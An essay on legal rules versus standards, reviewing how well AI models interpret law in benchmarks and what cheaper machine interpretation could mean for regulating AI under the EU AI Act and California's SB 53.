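# How machine interpretation of law could change the best form of AI regulation

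## What are rules and standards, and what does each cost to use?

Rules and standards are the two main forms that a legal command can take. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. An official or a court settles the content of a standard when applying it to a case, as with an instruction to drive reasonably. A driver can read the speed limit on a sign, but to follow the standard, the driver has to guess what a police officer, and perhaps later a judge, would think of a given speed on that road in that weather.

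Legal economists have compared rules and standards since the 1970s, mostly by asking what each costs to write, follow and enforce. They assumed that people would read the law, but AI systems now do some of that reading. Machine interpretation, the use of AI systems to read legal text and assess how it applies to given facts, could greatly reduce some of these costs, though not necessarily by the same amount for rules and standards. Governments that are now regulating AI therefore have reason to reconsider which form to use. They can write a detailed code, a large body of precise rules that draws many distinctions between cases, or rely mainly on broad standards and leave firms to work out how to meet them, an approach known as principles-based regulation.

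### The two forms in AI law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies across all 27 member states. It bans a few uses of AI outright and sets duties for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing. It also covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. Companies that supply these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The Act sets extra duties for a small group of models that it classes as posing "systemic risk", which is roughly the danger that the most capable models could harm public health, safety, security or fundamental rights on a large scale.

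One part of the systemic-risk provisions is a rule. The law presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). Anyone with the training records can calculate the total. The company's resulting duty to assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks is a standard. The Act mostly leaves open how much mitigation is enough, though a code of practice partly answers this.

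California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and is much narrower. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 too combines rules and standards. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state, normally 15 days, is a rule. The statute also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. That reasonableness test is a clear example of a standard.

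So lawmakers choose between the forms clause by clause, and each choice moves work from one group of people to another.

### Who does the work, and how often

Most later writers on those costs start from *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) by Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard. Kaplow treats rules and standards as two ways of doing the same work at different times. For example, somebody has to find out what speed is too fast. Under a rule, the legislature or agency does this in advance. Under a standard, drivers must work it out before they act, and a court must do so again afterwards.

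Rules and standards create costs at three stages. The first is writing the law, when a rule such as a speed limit usually costs more, because lawmakers have to study roads, cars and accidents before they can defend a number. They can skip that work if they write a standard such as "drive reasonably". The second is when people decide what to do, sometimes after paying for advice. The rule is cheaper here, because reading a sign takes a second, while predicting what speed a judge would consider reasonable may take a lawyer. The third is when officials and courts apply the law to what people did. The rule is again cheaper, because the court needs to know only the car's speed, while under the standard it has to hear argument about everything that might make a speed reasonable.

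The cost of writing a command arises once, while the other two costs arise each time someone applies the command, so which form is cheaper overall depends on how often the conduct occurs. Millions of people drive every day, so the study behind a speed limit saves far more than it costs. But people carelessly injure one another in an enormous variety of ways, most of them rare, and a code with an entry for each would consist largely of entries that nobody ever used. It is cheaper to tell people to take reasonable care and to work out what that meant in the cases that do arise. Frequency here means how often the same legal question comes up, not how many firms the law covers, since a single company may face one question thousands of times.

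Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to act on the law when they can easily find out what it requires. When that is hard, many of them guess. Some guess too boldly and cause harm, and others are so cautious that they give up things the law would have allowed. A standard that a court would apply perfectly can therefore do less good than a cruder rule, because the court applies it only after people have acted.

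When courts follow their own earlier decisions, the first ruling on whether some conduct was reasonable gives the standard content. Others can read that ruling before they act, much as if a legislature had written it. If the conduct recurs, a standard that took little work to write may therefore become more rule-like with each case. But the first few people act without guidance, and the standard's content depends on which disputes happen to reach a court.

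Machine interpretation most obviously affects the second and third kinds of cost, prediction and application. But AI may also make rules cheaper to write, so determining the direction of the overall effect requires a worked cost model.

In some cases, the cost of a rule hardly matters because nobody could write a good one. Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, explains that the drafters may know too little, there may be too many possible situations, or the drafters may be unable to put the rule into words. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks this is usually true of new technology, including AI. Legislators who write rules for it commit themselves to answers before the questions have settled, and agencies then find the rules slow and legally risky to update. Dickinson would mostly leave AI to general law that long predates it, such as fraud, contract and negligence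 law, and let courts extend that law case by case.

In Kaplow's terms, Dickinson counts the cost of rewriting a rule as part of the cost of writing it, and for AI that added cost could be large. But the argument combines several choices. A legislature can write a new standard just for AI, as the EU did with its systemic-risk duty, and so avoid detailed rules that soon need rewriting without relying on old law. Developing a standard case by case also requires lawsuits. If the feared harm is a catastrophe, waiting for the first lawsuit to settle what reasonable care required could mean waiting until the catastrophe has happened.

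### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule can be easy to apply and still get cases wrong. It is over-inclusive when it catches harmless conduct and under-inclusive when it misses harmful conduct. A 55 mph speed limit is over-inclusive on an empty road at noon and under-inclusive on the same road when it is icy. Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) made these errors part of the economics of lawmaking, as a loss that lawmakers should weigh against the savings from precision.

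The fullest illustration is in Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, and it concerns airline pilots. The US aviation regulator had adopted a rule in 1959 that nobody could fly a commercial airliner after turning 60. Colin Diver, a law professor, supposes that the aim is to retire pilots once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of training replacements, and compares three ways of putting that into words:

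- no one may fly after a sixtieth birthday;
- no one may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident;
- no one may fly who falls into any of the disqualifying combinations in a set of tables, which cover experience, hours flown, age, weight, blood pressure, eyesight and other measures.

Diver judges each wording on three qualities. Transparency is whether its words have a clear and shared meaning, accessibility is whether people can apply it without much effort, and congruence is whether it produces the results the policy aims for. The birthday cutoff is transparent and takes no effort to apply, but it grounds many safe pilots of 61 and may let some dangerous pilots of 50 keep flying. "Unreasonable risk" seems to match the aim exactly, but two examiners could read it differently, so some pilots would still get the wrong result. The tables are clear and might sort pilots accurately,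 but applying them is laborious.

Attempts to fix one weakness bring back another. If the regulator keeps the birthday cutoff but exempts robust sixty-year-olds, it has to define "robust." "Reasonably healthy" is vague, and a test of strength and running speed, which Diver suggests mockingly, would be clear but have little to do with flying. The regulator could instead keep "unreasonable risk" and add a list of factors to consider, such as age, physical condition and skill. That adds little clarity unless someone also says how much each factor counts, and with those weights the list starts to turn into the tables.

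Standards therefore produce misfits too, which comparisons of the two forms often overlook. In Diver's analysis, making a command more transparent may only replace errors of misapplication, where an official decides a case wrongly under a vague command, with errors of misspecification, where the drafter of a precise command has already gotten the case wrong. Comparing a real rule, misfits included, with a standard applied by an ideal judge makes the standard look better than it is.

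The 10^25 threshold fits imperfectly in the same way, because computation is a stand-in for capability. It covers models whose developers used a great deal of computation to little effect, and it misses capable models that developers trained efficiently. The AI Act allows exceptions in both directions. A company whose model is above the line may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission, which enforces these duties, may classify a model below the line as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold. Each of these provisions improves the fit but brings back some of the argument that a bright line was supposed to avoid. Diver predicted that defenders of the age-60 rule would likewise spend their days resisting demands for exceptions. Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007.

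How much misfit is tolerable depends on the subject, because different costs matter most in different fields. Diver's list of costs, adapted loosely from Ehrlich and Posner, has four entries: the rate at which people comply, the losses from over- and under-inclusion, the cost of making the rule, and the cost of applying it. Where people can easily hide violations, as with illegal fishing or the unsafe transport of chemicals, compliance matters most, and the law should be clear and easy to enforce. Agencies with huge caseloads also lean towards bright-line rules. Where a mistake is very costly, as in capital punishment or the regulation of speech, fit matters most, and lawmakers accept more intricate or flexible law.

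The cost of making the rule includes the cost of getting people to agree on it. People can accept a vague phrase while ignoring disagreements that a number would expose. Diver therefore expects legislatures and other bodies with many members to favour open-ended wording. That reasoning would help explain why a law that needed the approval of a parliament and a council of 27 governments contains a phrase like "assess and mitigate", which may reflect a lack of agreement more than a considered judgment that a standard suits the problem.

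### Timing and complexity are separate choices

Diver's three wordings differ in two ways, and treating them as one causes much confusion in debates about regulation. The first is whether the law gets its content before people act or when somebody applies it to what they did. The second is how many distinctions the law draws between cases. Kaplow's encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) covers them under separate headings, and the 1992 article had already emphasized the difference. All four combinations are possible, as versions of the speed law show.

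| | Few distinctions | Many distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** (content comes before anyone acts) | 55 miles per hour everywhere | A table of limits by road, vehicle, weather and time of day |
| **Standard** (content comes when someone applies the law) | "Drive reasonably", where courts look only at speed and type of road | "Drive reasonably", where courts weigh everything about the trip |

People who compare rules with standards tend to compare the top left of this table with the bottom right, and so credit the standard with a better fit and the rule with greater simplicity. But the better fit comes from the number of distinctions, and a long enough table of limits could fit as well if someone did the work of writing it. A standard can also be short without being simple. Diver noticed that the single judgment "unreasonable risk" may rest on as many unwritten smaller inquiries as the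 tables of limits spell out.

*A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (Kaplow, 1995), which the encyclopedia entry follows, models how many distinctions the law should draw. Acts that look alike may do different amounts of harm. A complex law separates them, which allows finer control than a simple law that treats them the same. But people then have to find out which class their act falls into, and officials have to check. If finding out takes more effort than it is worth, a person will act on a general impression of the law, and the extra distinctions will not affect what that person does.

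Suppose a city is worried about people pouring solvents down the drain, and only some solvents are dangerous. A simple rule bans pouring out any solvent. A complex rule bans only the dangerous ones, which spares people the expense of special disposal for the rest. A factory with tonnes of solvent will test it because the saving is large, so the complex rule is better for the factory. A householder with half a can in the garage will not test it and will decide on a hunch whether to pour it out. For householders, the complex rule brings no benefit, and an inspector who investigates must now run a chemical test. Whether the complex rule is worth having depends on how much solvent factories and householders each hold, how much the dangers differ, and above all how much testing costs.

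In this model, the cost of finding out the law is one of the main things that keep the law simple, and machine interpretation could directly reduce it. If a householder could photograph the can and learn which category it fell into, the case for the complex rule would be much stronger. So would the case for a complex standard, provided the machine could also predict how a court would weigh everything about the case. Lower interpretation costs are therefore more directly a reason to draw more distinctions in the law than a reason to prefer rules or standards. The usual contrast between detailed codes and principles obscures this, because a detailed code is both a set of rules and complex, while principles are broadly worded but may be very complex to apply.

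Complexity can also grow for reasons unrelated to fit. Kaplow notes in his entry that lawmakers may be unable to avoid it when parties find ways around simple commands.

### Doubts about the distinction

Several legal scholars doubt that the line between rules and standards is as useful as the cost account suggests. Clermont objects that the line is vague, because no one agrees on exactly what it measures or where along the scale a rule becomes a standard. Clermont would define a rule as a checklist of yes-or-no conditions and a standard as a command that calls for judgments along a scale. The AI Act's presumption involves both. Whether a model passed 10^25 operations is a yes-or-no question, but whether it exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite doing so is a matter of degree. Calling the whole arrangement a rule would hide the second question, which is a good reason to classify single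 conditions instead of whole statutes. This does not undermine Kaplow's account, which requires only that some commands have more of their content set in advance than others.

A more serious challenge is that rules and standards may become more alike in use. *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003), by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, argues that people tend to make rules more flexible and standards more rule-like as they apply them. Police officers commonly let a driver go at 58 in a 55 mph zone, and agencies grant waivers. Courts that repeatedly have to decide what is reasonable develop tests and presumptions to save effort, a process that Schauer named "rulification" in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005).

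*Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) examines how American courts turn standards into rules. US constitutional law allows the police to search a car if there is a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime, which is a standard. In one case, the Supreme Court of Florida was asked whether a police dog's alert was enough, and it turned the standard into something close to a rule. The police had to produce the dog's training and certification records, its performance in the field and evidence of the handler's experience. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision and told courts to look at all the circumstances. The Florida court had hardened the standard, as Schauer would expect, but a higher court could stop it from doing so. Coenen therefore distinguishes permissive standards, which lower courts may fill in with rules of their own, from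 mandatory ones, which they may not.

Convergence weakens the cost account but does not overturn it. If a rule and a standard on the same subject become more alike over time, the initial choice between them matters less than it seems. The choice still determines who fills in the details later and what guidance people have until then. Some convergence is already visible in the AI Act, where the bright line now has exceptions and the open duty now has a code of practice.

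The remaining doubt is about predictability, which Kaplow's account counts as the great advantage of rules. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan raised it in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). McBarnet uses the term "creative compliance" for following the letter of the law while working around its purpose, a practice also discussed in McBarnet's *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?* (2006). Once advisers build arrangements of this sort, the outcome depends on whether a court will read a rule's clear words literally or according to their purpose, which can be as hard to predict as what a court will find reasonable.

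A rule can also be unpredictable without anyone trying to get around it. Shiffrin (2010), writing in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that rules may use highly technical terms or depend on facts that are hard to discover. They may also be so voluminous, as critics say of the tax code, that nobody can apply them in a straightforward way, even if each provision is precise. Much of this objection, though, is about complexity. A single speed limit is still easier to predict than "drive reasonably". The objection applies to detailed codes, where a reader must find the right provision and then check how a dozen others modify it. A machine that reads the whole code every time would remove much of that difficulty, but not the unpredictability that comes from creative compliance.

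Standards can be clearer than they look when the people who use them share a trade. Diver imagines a community of pilots in which everyone understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "over 60". The standard would then be exactly as transparent to them as a rule that barred pilots from flying after their 60th birthday. The example is far-fetched, but it illustrates that predictability depends partly on the readers, so no one can measure it from the words alone.

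Diver proposed an experiment to measure a command's transparency, congruence and accessibility. Researchers would give a sample of the command's intended audience a series of hypothetical cases and ask them to apply it. How often the participants agree with one another would measure transparency, how often they agree with the answers the rulemaker wanted would measure congruence, and the time or money they spend would measure accessibility. Diver thought these measures were expensive and only proxies for the qualities themselves. Most of the expense disappears when the reader is an AI system, and researchers can give it thousands of cases and count how often it gets the law right.

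## How reliably can AI systems apply legal text?

Researchers have now run an experiment similar to Diver's on AI systems. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a dispute that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. Some judges had to apply a rule and others a standard, so the results allow a comparison of rules with standards as well as of GPT-5 with judges.

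### One car accident under a rule and under a standard

Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann ran the original study in 2017 and 2018. In the study's case, a woman is badly hurt in a car that a friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her collect all of it, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

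Which state's law applies to the accident depends on which state's court hears the case. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard under which the court must decide which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and apply that state's law. Klerman and Spamann took South Dakota's past decisions to mean the state where both people lived at the time of the accident. Their 2×2×2 design produced eight versions of the case by varying the court (Wyoming or South Dakota), the place of the accident (Kansas or Nebraska, with both people living in the other state) and which of the two people was more sympathetic. Because the accident never happened in the state where the two people lived, the rule and the standard always required opposite answers.

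Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same case materials as the judges, including both sides' arguments and the full text of the cited cases. They ran each version of the case 25 times, for a total of 200 decisions, and GPT-5 followed the law as the study defined it in all 200. The judges did so in 32 of 61 cases (52%). They followed the law in 10 of the 13 cases governed by a rule and 22 of the 48 governed by a standard, but 13 judges are too few to say much about the difference.

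Sympathy had no clear effect on GPT-5's decisions or the judges'. But the judges seem to have disliked the cap on damages. When the standard led to full compensation, 16 of 25 judges followed it, but when it led to the cap, only 6 of 23 did. Posner and Saran suggest that these judges wanted to do justice to a badly injured person and that the standard gave them the discretion to do so.

Results for other models varied widely:

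| Reader | Decisions that followed the law | Rule compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | Same |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Better under the rule |
| GPT-4o | 90% | All errors under the standard |
| o4-mini | 79% | No clear difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Better under the rule |
| Federal judges | 52% | 77% under the rule, 46% under the standard |
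| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | No clear difference |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 0% under the rule, 100% under the standard |

GPT-4.1 applied the law of the shared home state every time, whichever court it was supposed to be sitting in. It was therefore always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming, which made its overall score look like guessing. GPT-4o's mistakes resembled those of the judges. In 12 of its 21 wrong decisions, it considered where the two people lived after the accident instead of where they lived at the time, and about half of the judges who reached the same wrong result made the same mistake.

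Several weaker models found the standard harder than the rule, as people tend to, while the two strongest handled both without error. That matters for the choice between rules and standards, because a machine that could read only rules well would cut the cost of using rules but not standards. However, the evidence comes from one dispute with settled facts, and running one model 25 times is more like asking one person 25 times than asking 25 people. The two states' laws differ in content as well as form, so the judges may simply have found one state's approach more sensible.

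### Whether the standard had one right answer

Posner and Saran themselves doubt that the South Dakota results measure errors. The state's standard comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary of American law. Under it, courts consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. According to a comment in the Restatement, the law of a shared home state is "likely" to be the right choice on damages, and South Dakota's highest court chose it in two decisions. But the text also allows courts to weigh other considerations, even their own view of which state has the better law. One judge who chose Kansas law may have used the standard reasonably, pointing out that the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment all took place there.

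If so, the judges' 46% is partly a measure of disagreement, and GPT-5's 100% shows that it treated the standard as a rule. This is the rulification that Schauer described, except that a single reader did it in one step. Such consistency helps people plan, but it is not the same as accuracy.

The difference matters most for a person who wants to know how a judge will rule. GPT-5's answer would have matched the decisions of 10 of the 13 judges in Wyoming but only 22 of the 48 in South Dakota, slightly worse than a coin toss. In real cases, judges have clerks, more than the 50 minutes these judges had, and higher courts to correct them, so actual rulings are probably more consistent than this. Still, a model can interpret a standard the way a textbook would recommend and poorly predict how officials will apply it.

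*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses judges who have begun to consult chatbots. One of them, Kevin Newsom, used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping", which assumes that the word has one correct meaning and that the model can supply it. Recognizing ambiguity is a separate skill. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) tested it by asking GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal text in eight federal appeals cases was ambiguous, and the model's answer differed from the court's in four. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current models.

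Posner and Saran also doubt that judges should always follow the letter of the law. In their earlier study, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2025), they gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided. The judges were swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed and paid less attention to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had in a parallel experiment, and prompting did not make it decide like the judges. Legal realists, who hold that judges in practice weigh morals and policy as well as rules, would say that the judges' approach is how law adapts and keeps public support. On that view, a model that always follows the rules strictly could do harm. The objection has less force for a company asking what a regulation requires than for a court deciding someone's fate, but it applies fully to an agency that lets a model make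 its final decisions.

### Judging compliance with the AI Act

Deciding whether a company has met the AI Act is a much larger task than choosing between two states' laws. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on part of it. Under the Act, companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those for certain sensitive uses, must manage risks, look after their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. Most of these duties are standards. Companies have to document how they comply, but almost none of that documentation is public. The researchers therefore used a model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented systems, with uses such as hiring, exam proctoring and credit scoring. They aimed to make a third of the excerpts compliant and each of the rest breach one of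 five articles.

Six people with legal training, ranging from law students to qualified lawyers, scored the excerpts from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), with three people rating each excerpt. The models then did the same, using the same documents and the text of the article. Marino and colleagues compared each model's scores with the median of the three human scores, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.863, GPT-5 reached 0.849, and the weakest model, o3-mini, reached 0.624. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median human score on 113 of the 120 excerpts.

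The weaker models tended to be lenient, which is a problem for a regulator who wants to catch violations. o3-mini scored 54% of excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but did worse on the other three measures. The two best models were not lenient in this way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly stricter than the experts.

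The experts' disagreement with one another limits what these scores show. Their ratings agreed only moderately, at 0.651 on a different scale that also runs up to 1. One expert gave a credit-scoring excerpt a 1, while the others each gave it a 5. Of the six raters, one was consistently severe and another consistently generous. No court had yet interpreted these duties, and the technical standards that would detail them were unfinished. A model that matches the middle expert therefore interprets the Act as a small group of trained people would, and the authorities may interpret it differently. The benchmark also leaves out the duties on general-purpose models, including the duty to mitigate systemic risk.

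In a newer test, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) used 110 open-ended questions about the Act itself, each with a checklist of points that a correct answer must contain. They work with regenold, a company in the regulatory field that ran the test as a public challenge. GPT-5.5, a general model from the spring of 2026, covered every point on 89% of questions, whether it searched the web or worked from excerpts of the Act. In a harder version, each question followed a long conversation, and after the model answered, the user told it that its answer might contain errors. GPT-5.5 then scored 85% with web search and 89% with the excerpts. Two of the five specialized assistants that entered beat it overall, mainly because their answers were shorter and their citations more exact, though they were hardly any more correct.

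Some of the failures come from the marking. Systems most often failed a question about whether a tool that merely organizes information for a high-risk use is itself high-risk. The checklist required a plain "no", and most systems answered "not necessarily". That answer is defensible, because the Act treats such a tool as high-risk if it profiles people. Other failures were real mistakes. In one question, a contractor adapts a vendor's AI system, puts its own brand on it and uses it to run a region's gas supply. The contractor has the duties of both a supplier and a user, which are in different articles, and most answers missed one set.

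This second kind of mistake matters for detailed codes, because a code that draws more distinctions gives its reader more points to miss. Overall, the systems failed questions that the researchers had rated hard about twice as often as easy ones, but the hard questions also had about twice as many points to cover. Once Virgolin and colleagues allowed for the number of points, rated difficulty no longer predicted failure. GPT-5.5 got about 95% of individual points right. If errors were independent, a system with that accuracy would get a four-point question entirely right about 81% of the time and a ten-point question about 60%.

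### Identical questions, different answers

The best-known evidence against machine interpretation is that models give contradictory answers. Posner and Saran summarize the main studies. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 legal disputes and asked which side should win. The models often changed their answer when asked the same question again, even with randomness set to zero, and some did so on up to half of the questions. Jonathan Choi found that answers differ between models and depend heavily on how a question is phrased. Brandon Waldon and colleagues (2025) also found that slight rewording led to large changes.

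Later work on ordinary meaning is also discouraging. US judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a legal text. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers with those of people asked similar questions and found a moderate match at best. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for the Polish board that hears public procurement appeals, with judges marking the answers. The models got 72% of the factual content right, but their legal reasoning scored below 40%. One examiner remarked that an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A second model graded the same papers and gave quite different marks from the human examiners. Virgolin and colleagues also used a model as marker but gave it a checklist for each question, and a human reviewer who sampled 50 of its verdicts agreed with all of them.

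The finding that models give different answers to identical questions seems to describe the models of 2024 more than the leading ones of 2026. GPT-5 returned the same decision in all 25 runs of every version of the accident case, and did so again after Posner and Saran rewrote the instructions to tell it that it was in an experiment. GPT-5.5 mostly kept its answers when the user challenged them. But these checks are narrow, and neither study tested one question in hundreds of different wordings, as Choi did.

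Models still differ, as the table above shows, so a small firm with a cheap model may get a different reading from a large firm with the best one. The wording of the instructions also still matters when the task is complicated. In *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), models had to work out baggage fees from an airline's written policy by writing a short computer program. On 80 problems selected for difficulty, o3 got 91% right when the instructions included worked examples and 19% without them. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 78% and 3%. Some of that gap may come from trouble with the programming language rather than the policy, because a program that failed to run counted as a wrong answer.

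### Tests on tax law

Tax law is the closest available test of a detailed code. *SteuerLLM* (2026), which tests models on German university tax exams, describes tax law as highly codified, frequently changing and full of cross-references and numerical rules. In the United States, researchers mostly use a test set called SARA (the Statutory Reasoning Assessment), which pairs an excerpt of federal tax law with short stories about invented taxpayers. The model must either decide whether a statement about the taxpayer follows from the law or calculate the tax due.

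Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested twelve models from 2025 and earlier on tax-law questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% on the yes-or-no questions. Calculating exact tax amounts was harder. GPT-5.1 did best with 82%, and the older GPT-4o scored 10%.

The researchers suspected that the newer models had been trained on the test. To check, they asked each model to pick out the original SARA case from among several reworded versions. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 91 out of 100 and GPT-4o about 25. They then changed the numbers in the law, in the taxpayers' stories, or in both. GPT-5's score on the yes-or-no questions that need arithmetic fell from 98% to 85% when either set of numbers changed and to 73% when both did. GPT-4.1, which had shown much weaker signs of having been trained on the test, went from 80% to 84%. Some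 of GPT-5's drop may be because the new questions were harder, since their false statements misstated the tax by only 1 to 5%. On questions that asked for an exact amount, the leading models fell less, with GPT-5.1 going from 82% to 66% and Gemini 3 Pro from 81% to 73%. Rewording the stories without changing the numbers made little difference.

A model that has partly memorized an earlier version of a law is least reliable just after the law changes, and AI law changes quickly. Virgolin and colleagues based their questions on the AI Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, and by 27 July an amending law, the AI Omnibus, had introduced new deadlines and prohibitions.

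One remedy is to give the model less of the work. Kordjamshidi and colleagues also had each model translate only the taxpayer's story into a logic program, while a human-written program of the tax rules calculated the result. Scores on exact amounts rose from 10% to 82% for GPT-4o and from 73% to about 88% for GPT-5.2, and changing the numbers lowered scores much less. This works because a tax rule can be written as a program. Nobody can write "take reasonable care" as a program without first deciding what it means, which would turn the standard into a rule. The most dependable form of machine interpretation therefore currently favours rules, as long as someone has encoded them correctly.

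Models are much worse at encoding the law themselves. Dou and colleagues asked them either to write programs for both the law and the facts or to answer directly. On the 35 hardest SARA amounts, no model scored above 44% in any setting. Because these problems were chosen for their difficulty, the figure does not describe average performance, but people pay advisers to solve difficult problems.

The scores also depend on how strictly researchers mark. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true tax, so a 9% underpayment would pass. With that margin, four models that reason step by step scored between 89% and 97%, while two that answered directly, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 30% and 18%. With a 1% margin, the four step-by-step models scored between 81% and 90%. The excerpt is also short, at about 6,000 tokens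 (the word fragments that models process), while the whole US tax code runs to millions of words.

### Reading the law does not establish the facts

All of these tests supply the facts, but in real cases someone has to find them, and records are often incomplete or contradictory. Sadowski and Chudziak tested how models handle these problems by altering SARA cases. They either removed a fact that the calculation needed, such as the taxpayer's income, or added a sentence that contradicted another, so that a couple filed both jointly and separately in the same year. In both situations, the model should decline to answer.

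When a fact was missing, the models almost never produced the original figure, though some invented a number or answered zero instead of declining. When facts contradicted each other, the four accurate models gave the same answer as for the clean case 63% to 76% of the time, without indicating that anything was wrong. Yet the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions when asked only to check whether the facts were consistent. With an added checking step, the models declined to answer more of the contradictory cases (77% to 83%), and their accuracy on clean cases fell by at most about 5 percentage points.

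Contradictions are easier to detect than other false statements, since both conflicting statements are in the text. Checking the text cannot reveal a false statement that is consistent with everything else in it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) explains that training a model on statutes and judgments does not help, because evidence concerns everyday facts, such as whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time.

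*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve existing online tools that tell companies which of the Act's duties apply to them. Only two use AI. Most rely on the user's answers to a questionnaire, and the researchers found that the tools lacked checks on what users enter. They warn that companies may wrongly conclude that they comply. A more capable AI model would not fix this, because it would still depend on unchecked answers. The models in AIReg-Bench likewise judged a document rather than the AI system itself, and Marino and colleagues note that developers could write their documentation to get a favorable assessment from the model.

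In Kaplow's solvent example, a model could tell the householder almost for free how the law treats each solvent, but finding out which one is in the can takes a readable label or a chemical test. In AI regulation, the facts are sometimes simple to establish. To apply the 10^25 threshold, an official needs one number and some assurance that the records behind it have not been falsified. To apply the duty to mitigate systemic risk, someone has to find out what the regulated model will do when people try to misuse it, which takes experiments whose results the developer may not know in advance. A standard usually depends on more facts than a bright line does, so machine interpretation on its own removes a smaller share of the cost of applying it. The same difficulty arises with a detailed code containing hundreds of distinctions, because each distinction depends on a fact that someone must establish.

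Law also assigns a burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the evidence is insufficient. Linna and Linna point out that the rules for this are often complex and unwritten. A system that decides on weak evidence without applying them will make errors even if it understands every other provision. The AI Act, for example, places the burden on developers who seek the exception for models above the threshold, so a model stays in the systemic-risk group if the evidence is evenly balanced. An AI system that only compared the strength of each side's arguments would have no basis for that answer.

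## How far can automated compliance lower the cost of AI regulation?

Reading the law and establishing the facts are only part of what a regulation costs a firm. A developer with duties under the AI Act must work out what the Act requires and document how it complies. It may also have to change its model and delay the release while it does so. Machine interpretation directly lowers only the cost of working out what the Act requires.

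O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, distinguish the administrative cost of required paperwork from the substantive cost of re-engineering a product. They also count opportunity costs, meaning what a firm could have earned from the money and staff it spent on compliance, and what customers lose when a product never reaches them. For example, they cite a working paper which found that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, caused about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to leave. Cheaper legal advice might have saved some of those apps, but not the ones whose business depended on data they could no longer collect.

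### Ohm's case for "compliance zero"

In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, predicts that AI will bring compliance costs so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. Critics could still object that a law addresses the wrong problem or favours certain companies, but not that it is too burdensome to comply with.

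Ohm's prediction uses a narrow definition of compliance costs. It includes the effort of complying, even work that takes interpretation and judgment, but excludes the cost of changing conduct or design as the law demands. If a city bans facial recognition, its police may spend heavily on removing their systems and finding other ways to investigate, but Ohm doesn't count that spending. Compliance costs defined this way could fall to zero even under a law that put firms out of business.

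Ohm argues that compliance is mostly legal work, and mostly the more routine kind. Some US law schools teach it in one-year programmes, compared with three years for a full law degree. In randomized experiments, law students who used AI tools finished typical legal tasks faster and did most of them better. If AI speeds up legal work in general, it should help even more with the simpler part.

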